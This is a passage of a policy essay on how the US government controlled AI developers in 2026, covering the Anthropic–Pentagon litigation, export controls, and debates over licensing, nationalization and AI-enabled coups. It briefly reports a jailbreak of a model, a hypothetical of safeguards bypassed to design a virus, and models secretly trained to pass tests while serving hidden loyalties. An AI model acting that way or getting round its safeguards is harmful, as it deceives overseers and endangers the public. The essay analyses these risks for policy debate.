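Hegseth had also used a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its brief that this was a separate designation under separate authority. In April the court declined to suspend the designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. It had to weigh the harm to one company against interfering with the military's purchases "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

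On September 25, the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). Anthropic would not need a hidden switch to do this, because it trains each new version of Claude and could, in principle, teach the next one to be unhelpful in war. Lin had answered that the Pentagon tests every version before using it. That is somewhat reassuring, but a test may well miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

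The wording of the two laws probably also mattered. The 2010 law is about an adversary, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their interpretation, even though Congress had described different threats in its own words.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also complained that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive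 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Together, the two rulings block the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Any customer may stop buying a product, but the designation also restricts what other companies use in their work for the Pentagon and publicly marks the supplier as a security threat. After ten months of pressure and litigation, Anthropic still had not given up the two limits.

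### The voluntary framework of June 2

The next measures concerned the release of models to the public. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, the White House (2026) told officials to design a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced hacking abilities. It has three steps:

1. The director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
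2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump called off the signing in May, hours before it was scheduled, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead (Breaking Defense, 2026). David Sacks, his AI adviser, welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying a release. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interpreted the result as evidence that the administration still had little desire to regulate.

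In the order, Trump disclaimed any intention to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, and elsewhere Trump preserved every power that agencies already had. He also specified that nobody could enforce the order in court, so if an agency used another law to block a model, the developer could not rely on the disclaimer before a judge.

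In a sound reading of Trump's order, Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing without an existing or new statute, and expected the courts to stop any attempt quickly. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department found an existing statute that gave it much of the same power.

### The export controls of June 12

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Officials can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. On June 12, the department applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to organizations it had vetted. Fable 5 was a public version with extra safeguards that passed suspicious requests to a weaker model.

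Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, reports that the government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted it. A jailbreak of Fable 5 might give criminals hacking abilities that Anthropic had tried to keep from them, so officials had a plausible reason to act quickly.

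The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic closed both models to everyone that evening, presumably because an online service with customers around the world can't easily determine each user's nationality. The models returned on July 1, after 19 days.

A company has little recourse against this power. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets judges strike down agency decisions as arbitrary. Lin used that Act against the Pentagon's designation, and the judge in the Plan B case used it against the restrictions on the pill. A developer can still argue that the government violated the Constitution, for example by retaliating against its speech. But officials do not have to defend their technical judgement in court in the usual way, so a company could lose weeks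 of sales over a mistaken assessment with no practical way to correct it.

The power also has gaps. It applies to foreigners, so a developer that could verify its users might keep serving Americans. It also does little about weights a company has already published, so it is poorly suited to stopping the spread of dangerous models.

### OpenAI's limited launch

On June 26, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned a general launch but was limiting it "at the request of the US government". OpenAI also said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

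OpenAI has not cited any law that required it to wait. The Center for American Progress considers the export controls on Anthropic an implicit threat to every other developer, and is certain that OpenAI took note of them. The two episodes were only two weeks apart, which is consistent with that view. But there is no public evidence of an explicit threat, and OpenAI presented its decision as the best way to work with the government towards wider access. OpenAI may also have shared the officials' concerns, and outsiders can't tell how much fear or agreement influenced its decision.

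This kind of pressure is also hard to challenge in court. In a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court accepted that officials can violate the First Amendment by pressuring a speaker's business partners. A developer using that precedent would have to prove coercion, persuade a court that releasing a model is speech, and sue the officials whose goodwill it needed for its next launch.

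### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. Adam Conner made the fullest case for this view in August for the Center for American Progress. He argued that Trump now decided what standards new models had to meet, who could have early access, and when the public could use them. In his view, these steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step had created one. Conner again called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare.

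By then, much of the complaint was about secrecy. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, and several senators wrote to ask for details. In October, Conner noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Strictly, a licence is permission without which an activity is illegal. Commerce did require one for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but OpenAI would have broken no known law by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Conner's phrase therefore depends heavily on the qualifier "de facto", and two cases in one month are weak evidence for a permanent system. His claim about the effect is better supported. In June, Anthropic had to withdraw a model it had already released to the public, and OpenAI put off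 a general launch at the government's request.

The arrangement falls short on most of the safeguards that Mark and Scher draw from the speech cases. There is no public standard, no ordinary review by a judge, and no duty on the government to justify a refusal. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS reported. But the two interruptions lasted only 19 and 12 days, and a formal agency would probably struggle to examine a frontier model and write a reasoned decision in that time. Developers who want clear rules may have to accept longer waits.

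Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to the absence of limits. He imagines a president secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the public couldn't reliably find out if it did.

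### What a regulator would change

The measures of 2026 cover four of the five forms of government control, everything except ownership.

| Measure | Form of control | Company's recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | Command over use | Untested, since Hegseth did not carry it out |
| Ban across government and among contractors | Informal pressure | Lin struck it down |
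| Exclusion from Pentagon work | Informal pressure | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| 30-day framework | Privileged access | A developer can decline, at some risk |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Veto over release | Mainly constitutional claims |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Informal pressure | Almost none |

The two measures against Anthropic's business are the hardest to classify. They were formal orders, but Hegseth had first used them as threats to make the company change its terms, so they belong with informal pressure. If they had worked, the Pentagon would have gained something close to command over how the company's AI was used.

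The US government had a good deal of control over AI companies in 2026, even without an AI regulator. A company that opposes licensing to keep officials away from its releases has therefore already lost part of the freedom it wants to protect. Most of the measures were temporary, however, and a court blocked the most sweeping one. The measures also did little for safety in general, because the powers used let officials hurt a developer or stop a particular model, but not require every developer to test its models or fix what the tests found.

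Opponents of a regulator can argue that it would add new powers and leave the old ones in place. By default this is right, because a law that created an AI licence would not repeal the Defense Production Act, the export-control law or the procurement laws. American nuclear companies already face this kind of overlap. A company with an NRC licence still needs separate permission from the Energy Department to share certain reactor technology with foreigners. The James Madison Institute adds that officials who review models before release might begin by asking for reasonable safety measures and later ask for changes to what a model may say.

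The reply's success depends on what else Congress puts in the law. Conner wants the law to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. He would apply those protections to any restriction "regardless of the authority used", so an export control on a model would have to meet the same conditions as a refusal by the new regulator. Congress could also stop other agencies from blocking an approved model unless they had new evidence of danger. Without provisions like these, a licensing law would mostly confirm the opponents' fears.

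Informal pressure would be harder to limit, because no statute can prevent a president from calling a chief executive, but a regulator might reduce it indirectly. If an agency had tested GPT-5.6, licensed it and published its reasons, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for launching on June 26 as planned. That would depend on officials being unable to revoke the licence to punish the company for refusing a request.

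## Would nuclear-style treatment lead to a government takeover?

Some writers think the design of an AI regulator hardly matters, because a government that came to see AI as the equal of nuclear weapons would take control of it anyway. Others fear that the regulator's powers would let the government take control. A developer that wants to prevent a takeover has reason to fight those powers if the second group is right, but would gain little by fighting regulation if the first is.

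### Thompson's argument from power

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, made the case for the first view in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* in March 2026, a few days after Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI may come to match nuclear weapons in power. Amodei had suggested this himself in January, when he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
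2. Weapons like that limit what other countries can do to their owner. The United States could bomb Iran, but it can't safely bomb North Korea.
3. No state will tolerate an independent organization on its own territory that holds such power and resists the state's control.
4. A developer must therefore leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove its chief executive.

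Thompson was mostly making a prediction. He did not want Anthropic destroyed, and he agreed that current models did not yet rival the US military. But he also stated a preference, writing that he would rather see the government hold such power than Amodei. The blogger John Gruber (2026) noted that another technology journalist had called the essay a "full-throated case for fascism", but Gruber himself read it as a case against rule by corporations.

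Robert Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, criticizes Thompson for moving from what powerful governments tend to do to what people should accept. The criticism is fair for parts of the essay. A police officer can predict that thieves will rob an unlocked house without thinking they have a right to. Similarly, someone who believes Thompson's whole forecast can still want laws that make a takeover difficult, and probably has more reason to want them than someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely.

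Thompson's own example complicates his third step. The United States never accepted a North Korean bomb, but it has tolerated one since 2006 because the alternatives looked worse. States do tolerate a rival power if they are too late to stop it. A government with the motives Thompson describes would therefore want to act while a developer was still weak, so it would have to rely on forecasts of what the technology might become.

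The fourth step may also be less drastic than it sounds. A reactor operator already leaves final decisions on safety to Congress and a federal agency, and it is still a private company. Thompson writes that the government would care about everything Anthropic is allowed to do, which suggests more control than a licence would involve. But he never says how much control a developer would have to give up, which is what a supporter of nuclear-style regulation most needs to know.

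### Luckey's argument from democracy

Thompson quoted a post by Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, but kept it separate from his own argument. Luckey argues that contract terms such as a ban on autonomous weapons are less simple than they look. Somebody has to decide what counts as autonomous or defensive, including whether an aircraft carrier off a hostile coast is defensive. Luckey thinks elected leaders should make these decisions because they are matters of military policy. His argument is about who has authority over the armed forces, so it would apply equally if AI were no more dangerous than radar.

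The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts part of this in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026). He says he would probably have refused the deal with Anthropic in Hegseth's place. He imagines Elon Musk selling the military access to Starlink, his satellite internet service, while reserving the right to cut it off during any war Congress had not authorized. A commander can't depend on equipment that a hostile supplier may disable, even if the supplier's condition sounds reasonable. The worry was partly theoretical in Anthropic's case, since the company had no switch for cutting off the military's access.

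Luckey's argument gives a government a good reason to buy elsewhere, but not a right to make an unwilling company sell or to ruin it for declining. Wiblin points out that democracies normally let people refuse work they think is wrong, while states like North Korea do not. He also cites a YouGov poll for The Economist in which nearly twice as many Americans said AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools as said the military should use them however it wants. The poll can't settle who has legal authority, but it weakens the claim that officials were defending the public's wishes against a company.

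The venture-capital firm a16z, which invests in both AI and weapons companies, published a thought experiment supporting Luckey's side. In it, Robert Oppenheimer works for a private firm called McBombalds, which has built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The firm will let the government stage a demonstration but will not approve every lawful military use. It supplies bombs with a switch that disarms them near cities, and keeps its own arsenal without that restriction. Most people would find this intolerable. The unrestricted arsenal carries over well to AI, since a developer does keep an unrestricted copy of its own model. But in the story, McBombalds is the only supplier. If six firms sold atomic bombs and five of them attached no conditions, the government would have little reason to care about McBombalds' terms.

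### Smith's two arguments about weapons

Economics writer Noah Smith sides with Thompson in the first half of *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion, March 2026). He argues that a state cannot make laws or protect anyone if a private force can defeat it, which is why Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. In his view, if frontier AI becomes as powerful as a nuclear bomb, a company cannot keep full control of it. He imagines the head of the winning company as "the Emperor of Earth", and expects a handful of warlords if several companies succeed. He thinks developers can only submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

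The idea of a state monopoly on force comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who in 1919 described a monopoly on *legitimate* force. In his account, others may use force as far as the state permits it. Private guards, for example, can carry guns under state licences without ending the state's monopoly. The state needs final authority over the use of force, but it doesn't need to own the weapons. Smith's argument is therefore a good one against a developer that answers to nobody, but it supports licensing about as well as it supports a takeover.

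Smith makes a separate argument about the public's access to AI agents. He describes a teenager who gets around an agent's safeguards and tells it to design a deadly virus and find a laboratory that will make it. He argues that an agent that can do this is more dangerous than any gun, yet anyone can use one without a licence. Governments let people own cars, which can also kill, because the economy depends on them, and Smith accepts that a general ban on agents would be too costly. He doesn't set out a scheme for regulating agents, but he expects governments to act only after somebody commits a terrible attack.

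Rules of this second kind would mainly affect customers. A government could require a licence for the most dangerous functions, or make developers check who their users are, while leaving developers as private as gun makers are now. But officials would learn who used AI, and perhaps for what, so anyone who worries about surveillance has to weigh that against the protection the rules provide.

### Patel's comparison with industrialization

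Patel rejects the nuclear comparison. He argues that a bomb does one thing, whereas AI is more like industrialization, which changed nearly every part of the economy. By Thompson's reasoning, a government during the industrial revolution could have seized any factory and destroyed any manufacturer that refused its terms. Industry also produced frightening weapons, from bombers to poison gas, and free societies restricted those weapons. Patel wants AI rules to likewise ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and to limit what the government may do with AI.

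His history is right about ownership, but it leaves out how governments control the most dangerous industrial products. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants that handle ingredients for nerve agents. This lets governments check for weapons production before an attack without taking over the chemical industry. A ban on destructive uses relies on the threat of punishment, which does little to deter an attacker who expects to die or stay anonymous. So the comparison with industry seems to support some checks on AI systems before release, at least for abilities that could kill many people.

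Such checks can be narrower if engineers can separate the dangerous abilities from the rest. The journalist Derek Thompson suggested in an interview with Anthropic that the nuclear comparison holds only for the parts of the technology that resemble nuclear weapons. Anthropic tried to separate these parts with the safeguards on Fable 5, but the jailbreak in June suggested that the separation was incomplete. As long as it remains incomplete, a regulator that wants to control the dangerous part will probably need some power over the whole model.

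Patel's other reply is that a government that dislikes one developer's terms can go to half a dozen others, so it has a weak case for overriding anyone's property rights. But he concedes that if only one organization could build armies of robots and superhuman hackers, and might take over the world with them, it should not be a private company. His disagreement with Thompson therefore depends partly on his forecast that many companies will compete at every stage of the supply chain, and that a large number of them will match any advance within a year.

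Smith's warlords are a problem for this reply, because competition gives the state a choice of suppliers but would not protect it if each supplier could defeat it. Patel needs the stronger claim that rivals, customers and the government itself will all have models good enough to keep any one developer in check. That has been roughly true so far, but it could stop being true if one company's AI began improving itself much faster than anyone else's.

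Thompson's own policy views raise a similar difficulty. He supports open-weight models because he thinks closed ones would give their owners unimaginable power and that the best defence against AI is more AI. Hardly anyone would argue this way about nuclear weapons. If he is right about open models, AI differs from nuclear weapons in the same respect that was supposed to make a government takeover inevitable.

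### How states have treated powerful companies

The events of 2026 are weaker evidence for Thompson's forecast than they first appear. Wiblin asks what officials would have done if they had come to fear private nuclear weapons. Presumably they would have looked at the whole industry, worried about leaks to China, sent a bill to Congress, and tried to keep AI researchers on their side. Instead, they punished one company over a contract and signed an agreement with its main rival. The measures in June fit Thompson's account somewhat better, since they concerned dangerous abilities and also affected OpenAI. By the end of November, Anthropic had kept its two limits and was still in business. But nobody thinks its models rival the US military, so Thompson's prediction has not yet been properly tested.

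The East India Company is an older and more useful case. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions it as a company that took on some of the qualities of a state. This private British company collected taxes in Bengal from the 1760s, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000 men. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, created a government board in 1784 to supervise its rule in India, and took away its trading monopolies in later decades. The Crown did not take over the company's territory and army until 1858, after a huge rebellion.

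Thompson could fairly say that the state won in the end, though this took about 85 years from the first act of regulation. For most of that time, a private company and a supervising board shared power. The supervision did not prevent terrible abuses, so it is a poor model to copy. But the case does show that a state can coexist for a long time with an armed and partly independent company, and that a disaster may end the arrangement. A developer that wants to stay private therefore has a selfish reason to accept rules that make a disaster less likely.

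### Vague terms as leverage

Patel's main fear is that political leaders would abuse the power to regulate AI. Anthropic has written that the right comparison for the most advanced AI may be nuclear energy or financial regulation, and Patel calls this naive. He argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk" are so open to interpretation that they would give a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka". An official could call a model manipulative for telling users that the president's tariffs were a mistake. The official could also label a model a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance, or an autonomy risk for having any moral limits of its own.

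A law can narrow these terms. Amodei wants the power to block models limited to four named risks (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's draft bill also sets a numerical threshold. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) attacks it as permission to kill up to 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. His anger is understandable, but the threshold also protects developers from officials, because an agency that has to show a risk of harm on that scale can't easily block a model over a tariff joke.

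A 50-death threshold still leaves room for discretion, however, because somebody has to estimate before a model's release whether it could cause that many deaths, and honest experts may disagree widely. A president who could replace those experts could also change the estimate. Patel admits that some regulation is probably inevitable and that he doesn't know how to design it safely. The threats against Anthropic support his distrust, but officials made them under older laws, so a new law would add less to their power than he suggests.

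### Early access

A nuclear-style regulator would see each new model before the public did. Inspectors need this access, but a model that finds software flaws is useful to whoever has it first. If an agency spent three months testing a model that can break into banks and power stations, intelligence officers could use it during that time to find flaws that nobody else knows about. The owners of those systems would have no equally good model to help them find and repair the flaws. Under the June framework, the NSA already both sets the test and spies on foreign governments.

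*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research institute Forethought, treats exclusive access as one of three main ways in which a small group could use AI to seize power. If only that group controlled the best systems for hacking, planning and weapons design, it could gain a large advantage over everyone who might stop it. The report covers heads of state, generals and company executives. A few weeks of early access to a single model falls far short of a coup, but the advantage grows the longer others wait for access and the faster models improve.

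Legislators can limit this risk without giving up inspections. They could separate the people who test AI models from the intelligence agencies, and set a deadline for each review. Amodei proposes that anyone facing government action should have AI at least as capable as what officials use against them. For a company in a licensing dispute, that would mean access to whatever model the agency's lawyers and engineers were using. Such access would be harder to arrange in intelligence work, where the people affected usually don't know the government is acting against them.

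### Orders that nobody refuses

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Patel mentions the East German guards who would not shoot at the crowds on the night the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. He also describes Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged that a warning of five American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack. An army or police force of obedient machines would have no one like them. *AI-Enabled Coups* makes the same point about seizures of power, which have usually failed when too few soldiers and officials were willing to go along.

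Officials also run out of staff. American law lets the government buy a good deal of personal data without a warrant, but no agency has enough people to study it all. Patel estimates what it would cost to have AI watch every one of the roughly 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States. He assumes one image every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per image (tokens are the small units in which companies charge for AI), and a price of ten cents per million tokens. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each camera produces 3.15 million images:

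100 million × 3.15 million × 1,000 × ($0.10 ÷ 1 million) ≈ $31.5 billion

Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold every year, so the same job would cost about $3 billion a year later and $300 million the year after that. The estimate covers only the processing. Officials would still need to obtain the pictures, and shops and homeowners have many of these cameras. But the estimate shows how soon cost could stop being a safeguard. Ben Thompson shares the concern and observes that many protections people thought they had came from how much effort it took to get around them.

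The risk of a government takeover comes mainly from the government buying AI. An agency can buy an obedient model whether or not a regulator exists, and even if every leading developer refused to sell one, open-weight models would soon be good enough to monitor camera feeds. A release regulator would increase the risk in one way, by refusing to approve models trained to reject unlawful orders, but Congress could forbid it from refusing on that ground. Amodei suggests going further and requiring that autonomous weapons respond to courts and legislators, perhaps through a panel of judges with an off switch. He would also ban domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop agencies from buying data in bulk.

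### One national project

A government worried about leaks or a race with China might merge the leading developers into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper describes several ways in which a merger would concentrate power:

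- The project would hold the chips and staff that several companies now divide between them.
- Fewer outsiders would have the skill, or the motive, to notice and expose wrongdoing.
- With no rival to outsell, the project would have little reason to offer its best models to the public.
- It would be closer to the White House, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

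The benefits are uncertain. A merger would reduce racing among American companies, but China might respond by speeding up. A single project could probably guard its model weights better, but foreign spies would also try harder to steal them. Forethought concludes that centralization is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power, but says this is only a best guess. Good rules might reduce that concentration, for instance by letting other companies adapt and sell the project's models. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a powerful project could ignore them, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive.

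Some people favour a merger because they think it will happen anyway, usually on the grounds that each generation of models costs more to train than the last. Forethought replies that if N developers share revenue R equally and each spends C on training, they can all break even as long as R ÷ N is at least C. With revenue of $300 billion and a training cost of $100 billion each, three could survive. Rising costs therefore reduce the number of developers, but to one only if revenue is less than twice the cost of training.

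Licensing does not require a merger either. One way to govern *several* projects safely, according to Forethought, is to require a central body's approval before anyone trains a much more capable model. A reactor-style regulator could make a merger less likely by giving a worried government another way to act. But it might make a merger more likely if only one company could afford to follow its rules.

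*AGI and World Government*, another Forethought paper, says that if the first project to build AGI might become a kind of world government, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to lead it under a temporary arrangement than for a company or a single state to run it. This is close to Patel's concession. People who oppose a state monopoly today may well accept a public project if they become convinced that someone will have a monopoly.

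### Power in private hands

Without any of these government powers, a few executives would make the decisions, as Anthropic's executives did with Mythos Preview. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. He may have had good reasons, but a private citizen decided what an army at war could do, and neither Ukrainian nor American voters could remove him.

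Most of the mechanisms that make governments dangerous also apply to companies. A developer gets access first and can use a new model for months before anyone outside has heard of it. It can replace employees who might object or leak documents. It also writes the instructions that shape a model's character. If millions of people ask one company's model how to vote or invest, a small change in those instructions could influence them all at once. Patel remarks that companies have little wish to advertise their control over a model's character, because the same models may one day do most of the work in business and government.

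*AI-Enabled Coups* also warns of secret loyalties. A few engineers could train a model to behave normally in every test but serve its maker's interests when it matters. If the army bought that model, the company would have hidden influence over the armed forces. A government could do the same, but it would usually need the developer's help. The best protection is for independent experts to examine the model and how it was trained, but a company has a strong incentive to refuse them access unless the law requires it.

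A company's lead could also become permanent. Developers already use AI for much of their own research, so the one with the best model may pull further ahead. Forethought suggests putting the leading developer under outside oversight and requiring it to offer cheap access to models close to its best. The developer might also have to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best one. All these measures need a public authority that can give orders to a company, so people who worry about private power still need some state power.

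Companies face real but uneven checks. Customers can leave, employees can resign, and a company has no police force. Citizens can't leave a government nearly as easily, which is a good reason to fear the state more. But voters can remove a president after four years and courts can demand to see the government's reasons, while a chief executive with loyal shareholders faces neither check. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says he worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and says the industry should go further. Such a body may restrain a reckless executive, but a company designed it, and outsiders can't vote for its members.

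### Public stakes and confiscation

Public ownership would address the complaint that a few people control and profit from AI. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public should own half of each of the largest AI companies. He argued that the companies had built their systems on humanity's knowledge, so everyone should share in the wealth. New Kerala's *David Sacks Warns Government AI Control Could Create 'CCP-Style Social Credit System'* (2026) reports that revenue under his bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would fund social programmes and direct payments to the public.

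David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser, called the plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way, and that America might beat China but end up with a Chinese-style system of social control. He thought AI would go beyond moderating posts and "curate reality". Trump nevertheless responded favourably to the idea of public stakes within hours, according to Fortune (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, objected that support for government control was growing on both the left and the right.

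Trump's response was consistent with his administration's earlier investments. Fortune cites a Cato estimate that it already held stakes in about 20 private companies. Those stakes give the government very different amounts of control. In 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and agreed not to have a seat on the board. In US Steel it took a single "golden share", which was worth almost nothing as an investment but let the president block plant closures and a move of the headquarters. Norway's public oil fund, by comparison, owns shares in thousands of foreign companies without running any of them.

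Sacks's objection therefore depends on the voting rights. A fund with half of OpenAI's profits but no votes would have little influence over what ChatGPT says, while one with half the votes could block almost anything and would need only one ally to choose the board. Even a stake without votes has a drawback for safety, because the government would earn money from the models it is supposed to inspect. A regulator might hesitate to delay a launch if the delay reduced the payments to every household.

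Adam Thierer opposes all of these plans in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalization. He argues that both would leave officials deciding which companies to support and which technical approaches those companies should pursue, and that innovation would suffer because markets find good ideas by letting many people try. He prefers broad taxes or generally applicable regulations. Taxes could pay for Sanders's programmes without giving officials a seat on any board. But Thierer's argument is less helpful on safety, because markets show which products people want, and the buyer of an AI model doesn't pay for the harm it does to strangers.

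Ackerman wants to go much further than Sanders. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, and he cites an Anthropic researcher who sees a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. He argues that if people who believe this keep building the technology, the public should take it away from them. After some readers mistook his column for a plan to bail the companies out, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing. Much like Thompson, he sees the issue as one of sovereignty, and he thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to confiscate the technology.

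American law makes a government takeover of an AI company very difficult. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Defense Production Act originally let the government requisition property if it paid for it, but that power expired in 1953. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress, and the companies got their mills back. A takeover of OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore need a new law and a great deal of money, unless the owners agreed to it under pressure.

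The political objection to Ackerman's proposal is at least as serious. He fears that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but confiscation would give that state their models and put the president in charge. Sacks's warning applies much better to confiscation than to a fund without voting rights. Ackerman would presumably want democratic control over the seized companies, but the Defense Production Act doesn't provide for it.

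### Dahl on experts and voters

Thompson, Luckey and Ackerman all assume that government control means control by the people, or at least comes closer to it than company control does. The political scientist Robert Dahl questioned this in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). American voters elected the president who could start a nuclear war, but they had almost no say in how many weapons the country built, where it aimed them, or when it would use them. A small group of officials and specialists decided these things, mostly in secret, so in Dahl's view the public had never controlled nuclear weapons.

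Dahl compared this to guardianship, Plato's idea that a specially qualified minority should rule. Its defenders say that some questions are too technical for ordinary citizens. Dahl replied that decisions about nuclear weapons also require moral judgement, for example about how many foreign civilians a country may threaten to kill for its own safety. Knowing how a missile works does not make anyone better at answering that. He also did not think that people with both great technical knowledge and moral wisdom were easy to find, or that the public could rely on them to stay wise once they had power.

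The same objection applies to the people who now make decisions about AI. An engineer can measure how often a model helps with a dangerous request, but whether hospitals should go without a useful tool because criminals might misuse it is a question of values. Anthropic's executives made such a judgment when they held back Mythos Preview, and officials made another when they asked OpenAI to limit its launch. The public had little chance to take part in either decision. A licensing agency staffed by experts would have the same weakness if it worked in secret, even if every expert were honest.

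In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl proposed assemblies of about a thousand randomly chosen citizens, who would study a single issue for perhaps a year with the help of specialists and then announce their decision. He did not conclude that voters should decide every technical detail, and an assembly like this could not review each new AI model, because the model would be out of date before the assembly finished. It could recommend how much risk the country should accept in exchange for which benefits, and Congress could write the answer into the standard that a regulator has to apply. To block a model, officials would then have to show that it exceeded a limit the public had helped to set.

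## Licensing and inspection of nuclear power plants

Congress allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license a civilian reactor only with "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety, and the company applying for the licence must supply the evidence. This standard gives the NRC's engineers a lot of discretion but limits the decision to questions of safety. American companies have owned reactors under this kind of rule since the 1950s, when the government gave up its eight-year monopoly.

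### From public monopoly to private reactors

According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024* (Walker and Wellock, 2024), the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 launched civilian nuclear power in the United States. It let companies build and own reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The government still owned the enriched uranium and leased it to them, which gave officials a second way to control every plant. In 1964 Congress allowed companies to own the fuel, and by 1973 they had to buy whatever they were still leasing. They still needed a licence to possess the fuel, and for decades they relied on government plants to enrich the uranium.

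Congress gave up government ownership in stages but required licences throughout. In AI, private companies already own the models and most of the chips, so a law modelled on the 1954 Atomic Energy Act would require licences without transferring any property to the government.

The 1954 Act allows a return to state control only if Congress declares a war or a national emergency. The Commission may then take back nuclear material and order a licensed plant to run, as long as the government pays for any damage. An AI law copied from the Act would give officials command over private models in an emergency, so its drafters would have to decide whether to keep that section. The section is narrower than the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic without a vote in Congress.

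### Promoter and regulator

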